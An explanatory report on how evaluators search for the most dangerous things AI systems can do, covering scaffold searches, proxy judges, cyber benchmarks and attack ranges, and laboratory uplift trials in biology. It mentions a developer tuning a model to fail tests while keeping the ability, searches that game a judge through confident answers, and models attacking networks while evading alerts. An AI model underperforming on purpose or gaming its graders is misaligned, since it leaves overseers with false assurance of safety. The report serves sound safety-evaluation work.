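# Searching for dangerous AI capabilities when success cannot be graded automatically

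## Why does a search for dangerous capabilities need a cheap score?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a protected computer network or guiding an untrained person through laboratory work on a virus. AI companies run these tests on their own models, as do outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the research organization METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. The results inform decisions about which safeguards a model needs and whether its developer should release it. An evaluation that misses a capability can lead people to treat a dangerous system as safe. Evaluators therefore try to find the most a system can do, which may be much more than it does when simply asked.

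That upper limit depends on the whole configuration that evaluators test: the model, its prompt, its tools (such as a command line or a web browser), its computing budget and its scaffold (the software that prompts the model repeatedly, gives it tools and manages its memory). Getting a model to show the most it can do is called elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, lists techniques such as encouraging the model to break a task into parts, giving it a Python interpreter, picking the best of several attempts, and having several copies of the model criticize each other's work. According to AISI, such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

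Nobody can reliably tell in advance which configuration will do best. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds each on GAIA, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for general assistants. Excluding runs spoiled by a software defect, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions by 28 percentage points. One scaffold used a different browsing tool, which may explain some of that gap. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results contradicted this. A scaffold with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles beat the plainest one on the harder questions, but only for Anthropic's models.

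A model's score also depends on its computing budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

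METR gave three reasons for this extra effort in guidelines from 2024. Someone may modify a model after stealing it or after its developer publishes it. Users of a public model will try many prompts and tools, and it is hard to predict how much the clever ones will achieve. A developer could also have tuned a model to fail the test's particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability, which is harder to hide if the evaluator actively tries to draw that ability out. METR tells evaluators to run several versions of a system and keep the one that performs best, or justify running fewer.

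### The search loop

An evaluator can do all this by hand. An adaptive search automates it by using the scores of past trials to choose what to try next. *HARNESSFLOW* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search for ordinary tasks such as fixing software ("harness" is another word for scaffold). The search first runs a simple scaffold five times on about 100 tasks and records the average score. It then picks one of the five best scaffolds found so far, favouring high scores and, less strongly, designs it has not yet developed much. A coding agent reads the code, scores and records of earlier runs and writes a modified scaffold. The search runs and scores this candidate on the same tasks, records the result, and picks again. After fifteen attempts, it keeps the candidate with the highest score.

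The highest of sixteen scores is high partly by luck, and a scaffold can end up fitted to the tasks used to improve it. Hong, Wang and their co-authors therefore run the winning scaffold on about 200 fresh tasks and report that score, which averaged about 11 points above the starting scaffold's. In the extreme case, as Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, anyone can reach 100% by putting the correct answer in the prompt.

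The HarnessFlow paper writes the quantity that the search tries to maximize as an average:

s(h | D) = average, over all tasks (x, y) in D, of r( Agent(m, h, x), y )

Here m is the model, which stays fixed, and h is the scaffold. D is the set of tasks, each with an instruction x and a success criterion y. Agent(m, h, x) is the outcome when the system works on x, such as an answer, a file or a changed database. The function r compares that outcome with y and returns a grade between 0 and 1. The search looks for the h with the highest s. A search for dangerous capabilities can also vary the prompt, the tools and the budget, so h can stand for the whole configuration.

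An evaluator who worries about real harm wants r to measure the true outcome, whether that is an exploit working against a live system or a laboratory procedure succeeding when someone carries it out. A program can rarely check that within seconds, so the evaluator uses a proxy score instead, a quicker measurement that should rise and fall with the true outcome. The search then maximizes the average proxy score, and the true outcome no longer appears in the formula. Hong, Wang and colleagues say that their method applies only to tasks that have an automatic grader.

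### Right and wrong verdicts

Suppose an evaluator asks an AI system to work out why 100 harmless laboratory experiments failed. The true outcome is whether each experiment works once somebody follows the system's advice. Repeating 100 experiments takes too long, so a panel of biologists reads the answers and passes or fails each one. Their verdict is the gold label, the most trusted check available. A judge is a language model or trained classifier that grades another model's work. It grades the same answers, and its grades are the proxy score.

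| | Experts: success | Experts: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Judge: failure | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The eight failures that the judge passed are false positives, and the four successes that it failed are false negatives. Precision is the share of trials marked as successes that really are successes, which here is 16 out of 24, or 67%. A third of the successes the judge reports are therefore false, even though its verdicts match the experts' on 88 answers out of 100.

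The table treats the experts' gold labels as always right. These labels are the best evidence an evaluator can get, but they can still differ from the true outcome. METR (2026) asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written code changes, to compare an automatic grader with the standard that real projects apply. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, experts agreed with one another on 71% of comparisons, and an automatic grader agreed with the experts on 66%.

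### The price of a verdict

Evaluators do not have experts or the laboratory do the scoring inside the loop because there are too many outcomes to score. Testing 15 configurations on 100 tasks, with five runs of each task, produces 15 × 100 × 5 = 7,500 outcomes. Dropping the repeats would save money but make the scores noisier, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, who worked at AISI, typically collected five answers per question for the same reason.

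Automatic grading is cheap at this scale. The judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cost between about $0.01 and $4.11 per 1,000 verdicts. Each verdict applies one criterion of a marking scheme to one piece of text. With ten criteria per outcome, the whole search needs 75,000 verdicts, which would cost between about $1 and $310. Judging the full record of a long agent run will cost more.

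Running the system is the larger expense. The scaffolds that HarnessFlow found cost about $0.10 per task, or $750 for 7,500 runs. Hard cyber tasks cost more. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average run cost around $10 with a limit of 50 million tokens, so 7,500 runs would cost $75,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that 242 runs of agents through whole benchmarks cost about $46,000, or $190 each. At that rate, the 75 passes in this example would cost about $14,000, which is between the other two estimates.

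Expert grading would make the search slow and expensive. Each comparison in GDPval took an expert over an hour. At one hour per verdict, the search needs 7,500 hours of expert time, about four years of full-time work for one person. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, paid biologists $200 to attempt a task with a five-hour limit, which is $40 an hour for someone who uses the full five hours. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the labor of specialist cancer doctors at up to $500 an hour. At these rates, the grading would cost between $300,000 and $3.75 million. Hiring more experts saves time only up to a point, because the search cannot propose its next configuration until the last one has been graded. Ten experts working 40-hour weeks would need more than a week for each round and about 19 weeks for all fifteen.

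The best public figures for laboratory work come from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a trial run in the summer of 2025. It split 153 novices into a group with AI and a group with only the internet, and gave each person up to 39 four-hour sessions in the lab. METR reported in February 2026 that the trial cost $1.9 million, ran for eight weeks and took a team of four more than a year of work. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Fifteen such trials, one per configuration, would cost $28.5 million and take 120 weeks if run one after another.

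| Source of the verdict | Cost of scoring one search | Time for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic judge | $1 to $310 | Small beside the runs themselves |
| Expert graders | $300,000 to $3.75 million | About 19 weeks with ten experts |
| Laboratory trials | $28.5 million | 120 weeks, one after another |

The last row is somewhat unfair to laboratory trials. METR's post notes that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another AI model to a trial is straightforward, so one trial of fifteen configurations would cost far less than fifteen trials. But the organizers would have to choose all fifteen before the start, so they couldn't use the results from one configuration to choose the next, as an adaptive search requires.

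In the same post, METR argues that cost is less of a barrier to such trials than people assume. It compares the $1.9 million with the cost of two well-known biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test (an estimated $0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million), and says the main shortage is skilled staff. This seems right for the use METR has in mind, which is a trial perhaps twice a year to check what the benchmarks indicate. But it doesn't apply to a search, because a benchmark's makers pay for it once and anyone can then rerun it on a new configuration for little more than the price of the tokens, whereas a new trial needs new participants and another eight weeks. METR acknowledges the point about reruns but fairly replies that AI systems outgrow most benchmarks within months, so the yearly costs are closer than they look.

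*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) makes the same distinction for scientific research. In mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money, methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved on bounds that had stood for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and provides only part of the information researchers want.

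AISI makes the usual compromise between expert and automatic grading. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen call expert grading of every answer "too expensive and time-consuming to be practical", so an automatic grader does most of the grading. When a new AI system arrives, experts typically grade 50 of its answers for each set of questions. The team compares these grades with the automatic ones to check the grader, and doesn't use them for routine scoring.

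### What the score has to do besides being cheap

As well as being cheap, a useful score must separate weak configurations from slightly better ones, because a search advances through small improvements and can follow only those it can detect. Suppose a change doubles the success rate on a task set from 1% to 2%. Over 500 runs, the expected number of successes rises from five to ten. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such counts by about four, even if the runs are independent, so the search will often miss a real doubling or mistake noise for one. HarnessFlow allows for this noise by relying less on score differences when choosing which scaffold to develop, the less precise the scores are.

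This problem is worst for pass-or-fail verdicts on hard tasks. Only about 6% of participants in the laboratory trial completed its core sequence of tasks. The researchers say that when so few people finish, the failure of such verdicts to measure partial progress is a critical limitation. They had also recorded milestones, intermediate steps whose completion they could check separately. Similarly, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen give credit for partly correct answers because they want scores to rise as smoothly as possible with ability.

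The remaining requirement is the hardest to meet: the score must keep tracking the true outcome for the configurations that the search selects. A judge that agrees with experts on ordinary answers may still disagree with them on these. For example, the search might compare the configuration in the table above (A) with one that writes longer and more confident answers (B). Experts would pass only 15 of B's 100 answers. The judge passes 12 of those 15, but it also passes 20 of the 85 failures because of their confident tone, for a total of 32. The search now ranks B above A by 32 to 24, although experts would pass 20 of A's answers and only 15 of B's. The judge's precision has dropped from 67% to 38%, and no score used in the search would reveal the mistake.

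Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen warn similarly that a grader's good record on a weaker model's answers does not guarantee a good record on a new model's. They also note that reporting the best of several answers would take extra care, since the gain might come from "optimising against the grader model". B might be a rare accident among configurations drawn at random, but a search that ranks by the judge's marks will keep B and use its next attempts to refine it.

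## How much of a cyberattack can a machine check?

In many cyber tasks, a program can run the attack against a copy of the target and check the result. Evaluators can then use that result directly in the search objective, without a judge. A confident tone could sway the judge in the last example, but it can't make a broken exploit work. How closely the result matches the true outcome depends on what the program checks.

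### What each check establishes

In a capture-the-flag task, the evaluator hides a secret string (the flag) in a system that has a weakness, and the AI system passes if it submits the right string. A long random string is practically impossible to guess, so a pass shows that the AI system reached the flag, but not how. ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine (part of Google's Chrome browser), the Linux kernel and other programs, tests whether a model can use a particular flaw to gain the ability to run any code on the target. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the benchmark checks for that ability with a secret string, and a language model then judges whether the attack used the assigned flaw.

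A crash is just as easy to detect. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past flaws in real software, requires the model's input to crash the faulty version of a program but not the repaired one. Testing the repaired version ties the crash to the specific flaw, but it can also fail a model that crashed the program in some other way. Epoch AI notes that the instructions don't make this restriction very clear, and that frontier models cause a crash of some kind more than 95% of the time.

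Some memory errors corrupt a program's data without stopping it. Testers catch these with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks to a program and reports the type of error and its place in the code when a check fails. A sanitizer report gives more detail than a crash, but neither shows that an attacker could use the error to do more than make the program fail.

To establish that, the evaluator has to check what the attacker can now do. CVE-Bench has 40 web applications with known flaws, and a model passes if its exploit achieves any of eight results, such as reading files or gaining extra privileges. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8 and gives credit for each of 16 capabilities, up to running arbitrary code. Anthropic's SCONE-Bench contains 405 smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Its main measure is how much simulated money a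 model steals, so the score also partly reflects each target's value.

Passing any of these checks is strong evidence of the specific thing checked. A failure is harder to interpret because the task may be impossible. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its flaws allow an attacker to run code, even with the standard protections switched off. A perfect system would therefore score around 65%, and testers who used their search budget on the remaining tasks would learn nothing from them.

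### Searching with a reliable check

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much an attacker can gain from a check of this kind, which they call a strong verifier. They argue that cyber tasks suit automated improvement because it is usually obvious whether the attacker has obtained the hidden information. An attacker with a strong verifier needs no expert to identify which attempts worked, and can keep trying as long as the likely profit covers the computing bill. In the formula for the search objective, r is 1 when the system solves the task and 0 when it doesn't, so the search maximizes the true outcome.

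The team put Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, a model anyone can download, in an existing scaffold for flag tasks. Their main test was InterCode CTF, a set of 100 tasks from a competition for high school students. They dropped ten unsolvable tasks, used 54 to develop improvements and kept 36 for testing. The original system solved an average of 58% of the test tasks on a single attempt. The team then gave an imagined attacker eight hours on one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker could not use a stronger model or outside knowledge.

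They compared five ways to spend this budget:

- making more attempts at each task
- allowing more rounds of interaction within an attempt
- having the model rewrite its own prompt after each failure
- fine-tuning the model on its own successes
- having the model redesign its scaffold

The best result was more than 40% above the baseline. If that is a relative increase, the rate rose from 58% to at least 81%. Rewriting the prompt helped most.

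Part of this gain comes from allowing the attacker more than one try. The baseline counts single attempts, whereas the improved figure gives credit for a task if any of several attempts succeeds. The usual measure for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose an evaluator has recorded n attempts at a task, of which c succeeded. Then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

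C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the record all failed. With three successes in twelve attempts, the same system scores 25% for k = 1 and 84% for k = 5.

Whether the extra credit is fair depends on the target. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can copy or reset, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, from targets that change with every attempt, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. With a copy, an attacker can fail a hundred times, losing only computing time, and use a flag check to find the one success. An attacker facing the login page may get only one attempt, so they have to make the improvements beforehand by fine-tuning the model or redesigning the scaffold, both of which took more computing power in the experiments.

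An evaluator therefore has to decide which attacker to imagine before starting a search, because the choice can change which configuration performs best. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned their model for longer, it did better on the development tasks when given a single attempt, but its attempts became more alike and it did worse when given many. The same reliable check graded every attempt in both comparisons.

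Results can be noisy even when the check is reliable. Redesigning the scaffold, the method closest to the search loop described earlier, produced better scaffolds than the original, but progress was erratic because the only feedback was an average over 54 development tasks. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators at least keep raising the number of attempts and rounds until the score levels off, and that they show that it has.

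The 58% baseline is now far out of date. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Epoch AI judged that the same model had essentially saturated Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level flag tasks that Wei and colleagues also used. A search can't rank configurations on tasks that all of them solve, so evaluators have to keep finding harder tasks. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have seen descriptions of the older ones in training, and an automatic check can't distinguish skill from memory.

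### Whole attacks on simulated networks

Flag tasks mostly test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion can require dozens of steps across many machines. To test these longer attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services. Its early ranges contained a planted chain of weaknesses for an attacker who already had access to the network. Because the designers knew the route, they could score a run by how many steps it completed.

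The Last Ones, a simulated company network, has 32 such steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

The step count also showed where runs had stopped. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. A pass/fail grade alone would have suggested that the model was bad at this. A later version of the model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

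One objection to planted weaknesses is that real companies don't deliberately leave a route for attackers to find. AISI's next large range, Zero Energy, has no planted weaknesses. Its designers worked with the security firm SpecterOps, followed many standard defensive practices and had the UK's National Cyber Security Centre review the result. The work took five months. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both models broke through in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards off.

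GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with a twelfth lost to an unrelated technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI adds that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An adaptive search is meant to settle that kind of doubt, but if every run scores zero, it has no basis for choosing what to try next. On a range with a planted route, the search could at least use the number of steps completed as a score, but without such a route the evaluator has no ready list of steps to credit.

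Running the tests would be affordable. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs. At those figures, testing 15 configurations with five runs each would cost $12,600, and checking whether each run succeeded would add almost nothing. Testing one configuration at a time, with its five runs in parallel, would take about ten days.

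Zero Energy also showed that a verdict can be correct even when the test differs from the one the evaluator intended. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the aim was to test whether models could discover and exploit a path through the network on their own. A setup error gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but AISI says that they in effect began like an attacker who already has a foothold. The models compromised the network, but the test does not show how they would have done from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

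### Defenders, stealth and the value of the target

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching the network and responding, so the result can't show whether the models would have escaped notice, kept their access or caused serious damage on a live network. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A smaller network gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search through, so it is hard to say whether the size made the task easier.

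The earlier ranges were even easier. They had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* quoted the limitations section of AISI's paper on these ranges, which says the researchers counted the security alerts each model triggered but left them out of the overall scores. They acknowledged that a model may be less of a threat if it completes more steps but triggers many alerts.

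This omission matters more for a search than for a single test. Suppose one configuration completes 24 steps and triggers 60 alerts, while another completes 20 steps and triggers two. A search that counts only steps will keep the first and develop it further, although the second might be more dangerous to a company with a working security team. Alerts are easy to count, and AISI already had the numbers, but it is hard to decide how many steps to subtract for each alert because that depends on how quickly the defenders respond.

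A machine can check stealth against fixed software, since the detection program either raises an alarm or doesn't. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* lists evasion as one of three domains in the company's set of 22 short cyber challenges. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once. But human defenders adapt to what they see, and an evaluator can't reset them for the next run. Searching against a live security team would bring back most of the drawbacks of expert grading.

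Success on an undefended range is useful evidence about real networks. AISI describes the Zero Energy result as "a floor, not a ceiling". During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems in the course of security tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the models used basic means in most of these cases, such as reusing exposed credentials, so some live targets are evidently no harder than a range.

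For a working attack to cause actual harm, somebody has to want to carry it out, choose a target worth attacking and use it before the owner repairs the flaw. Martin noted in September 2026 that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. A cyber range can't measure any of these factors, because the evaluator chooses the target and orders the attack.

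### Finding flaws and using them

Epoch AI's review of Claude Mythos Preview shows how much the evidence changes when success can't be checked automatically. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. To test the claim about exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from three to 13 months, but even its lower end is a clear gain.

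The best models had already saturated every benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch AI had to look at what happened when companies used the model. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The increase coincided with the model's release to selected organizations, but also with a surge in spending, as Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the effort. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Only a comparison at equal budgets could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the spending.

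The test on curl, a widely used library for transferring data, suggests a smaller gain. Curl is among the most heavily audited software in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one real flaw, of low severity, and reported four false positives. That is a precision of 20%, although five reports are too few for a reliable estimate. The maintainers considered the number of false alarms low. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced kinds of flaw than earlier tools had. Other users were more impressed. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite security researchers, but noted that it had not found entirely new classes of flaw.

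These verdicts came from people who knew the software, and a program probably could not have replaced them. A sanitizer can confirm that a memory error exists, but an engineer has to work out whether an outsider can reach the faulty code in normal use, whether the finding is new and how much damage the error could do. Severity can also depend on what else is wrong with the system. Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks both noted that Mythos Preview could combine several low-severity flaws into one serious exploit. Scoring each flaw separately would undervalue that ability.

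People have less to assess when a model can write a working exploit for a flaw it reports, because a program can observe whether the exploit works. Epoch AI attributes the model's fairly low rate of false alarms partly to its ability to check suspected flaws by building exploits for them.

### Which tasks can a search score directly?

The search can use the true outcome when a program can observe everything the evaluator wants to know. The clearest cases are flag tasks and exploits for a named flaw in an unchanging copy of the software, provided the copy has the same protections as the version people use. The table shows how much human judgment the other tasks need.

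| Task | What a program can settle | What experts still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a known flaw | Whether the exploit works on this copy | Little, if the copy matches the real product |
| Taking over a simulated network | Whether the system reached its objective there | How far the range resembles real networks |
| Avoiding detection | Whether fixed software raised an alarm | Whether a security team would have noticed |
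| Finding new flaws in real code | Whether an input triggers an error | Whether the flaw is new, reachable and serious |
| Harming a real organization | Almost nothing in advance | Choice of target, likely damage and speed of response |

For simulated networks, experts do most of their work before the search starts, when they design the range and decide what counts as success, and they don't have to review every run. But when the task is to find new flaws, each configuration produces new reports, and someone has to assess those reports before the search can compare two configurations.

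Evaluators can automate some of this grading by asking for a result instead of a report. In Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, models must find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware to achieve concrete security objectives. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on between 14% and 17% at each of these levels, and neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. Differences of that size could guide a search without anyone having to read a report.

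However, such a test gives no credit for a real flaw that the system finds but can't yet exploit. These false negatives are a serious problem for an evaluator who wants to know the worst that a model could do, since a better configuration or a human partner might supply the missing exploit. Experts could spend their limited time on plausible reports that have no working exploit, and leave the rest to the machine.

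## What can stand in for the laboratory in biological tasks?

A program can't run a laboratory procedure the way it runs an exploit, because someone has to grow the cells, wait for days and measure the result. If the procedure would make something dangerous, no responsible evaluator will carry it out. So even the gold label in biology comes from a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one, and most evaluations use substitutes even further removed from laboratory work.

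The table lists the usual substitutes, starting with the furthest from the true outcome.

| Substitute | What it measures | What decides the grade | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge tests | Recognizing correct facts | An answer key | Models outscore experts on most |
| Troubleshooting questions | Practical advice on experiments | An answer key | Models outscore most experts |
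| Expert-graded protocols | Writing a plan that looks workable | Expert opinion | Depends on the marking scheme |
| Computational tasks | Steps that people do on a computer | Often a program | Not the newest tasks |
| Harmless laboratory tasks | Carrying out real procedures | Laboratory measurements | No |

### From exam questions to laboratory work

Knowledge tests are the easiest substitute to run. In LAB-Bench, a test of skills for biology research, the model picks one answer from a list and a program compares it with the key. A correct answer shows that the model can recognize the right option, but not that it would bring up the same point when a confused beginner needed it.

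The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of troubleshooting questions, which are closer to laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works ("in silico" means on a computer). Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model has to mark all the true ones and none of the false ones. Random marking would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. Experts averaged 22% when they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues.

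In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties. METR points out that companies once relied on below-expert scores to help rule out danger, but can no longer do so on most biology benchmarks. A search can keep using such a test for longer, because experts average only 22% and a model can beat them while still getting most questions wrong. The score may therefore still separate better configurations from worse ones.

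In an expert-graded test, the system has to write the whole plan itself, with no list of options to choose from. In LifeSciBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2026, outside experts judge work from six areas of life-science research. But experts who read a plan judge only whether it should work. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, stress the large gap between describing a procedure and carrying it out, especially for people without training.

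Some biological work takes place entirely on a computer, so evaluators can test it directly. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether agents can recreate specialized biology software from limited published information. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data, and current models still fail some of them. In tasks like these, the system completes a real step of the work, but it is unclear how much of the whole job that step represents.

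Harmless laboratory tasks come closest to the true outcome. Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory list what such a task needs, in order of importance. It must be safe even when a beginner makes mistakes. Hardly anyone should be able to do it without AI, so that AI has room to help. It should resemble something a realistic attacker would do, with the equipment that attacker would have. People should be able to attempt each part even if they failed the one before. The results should be measurements that depend as little as possible on an observer's opinion.

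### The largest laboratory trial

The best evidence of this kind comes from a 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues, which tested whether chatbots help beginners with work that resembles building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 153 novices, 81% were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone first took the same four-hour course on using language models.

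Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The middle three formed the core sequence. The instructions gave only the goal of each task, so participants had to find a method and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

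The completion rates below come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

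Four people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five without it. The ratio of the completion rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

Cell culture showed the clearest sign of a benefit from AI. The difference in the table falls just short of statistical significance, but among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without it, a significant difference. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner.

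Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%. The estimated ratio for the core sequence is 1.32, even though the AI group did slightly worse there, because the model also draws on the other results. The researchers chose this analysis after the planned one had proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than one chosen in advance.

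### Why can steps and completions disagree?

Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the first being to start the task, and counted how many people completed each step. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead for the next few steps. The researchers also ran a better analysis, which uses only the furthest step each person reached. It gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

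The one exception was the last step of DNA assembly, where participants had to make two pieces of DNA without errors. With AI, 22 people made at least one piece that was correct or nearly so, compared with 18 with the internet alone. But 12 people with AI completed the task, compared with 14 without it. A search would therefore rank the AI setup higher if it scored people on making at least one piece, but lower if it scored them on completing the task.

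One possible explanation is that AI helped weaker participants reach a late step that they then couldn't pass. If it helps people find a method and order materials, but not with whatever stops most of them from finishing, a score based on steps will exaggerate its value. The other is luck, since chance could easily produce differences of four people and two people in groups of this size.

More completions would have helped decide between these explanations. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. At the completion rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lead at the earlier steps doesn't decide between them either, because nobody knows whether those participants would have finished with more time.

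Step scores also depend on how evaluators define the steps. For virus production, the intermediate milestone was getting a minimum share of cells to take up the DNA, and ten people in each group reached it. Yet 14 people in the AI group met the criterion for final success, so at least four did so without reaching the milestone. After the trial, but before learning who was in which group, the researchers had lowered the threshold for final success, which may explain the mismatch.

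The records for DNA assembly contained the opposite error. In November 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The trial had credited 56 people with requesting the right materials, but many of them had ordered several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, only 29 of them used a combination and method that could have worked, so this step had a precision of 52% as a test of whether someone had a workable plan.

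The correction changes the explanation for the low completion rate. With the original count, 56 people had a workable plan and only 12 succeeded, so the main obstacle seemed to be a lack of hands-on skill. With the corrected count, 27 of the 44 people who failed had a plan that could not have worked, although some of them would probably have failed in the laboratory anyway. Choosing the pieces of DNA is purely computational, so evaluators can test new configurations on that step without a laboratory. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

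A trial can also be uninformative because its task is too easy. In the Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Even if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. Experts briefly helped anyone who got stuck, so the figures don't show what novices could do alone.

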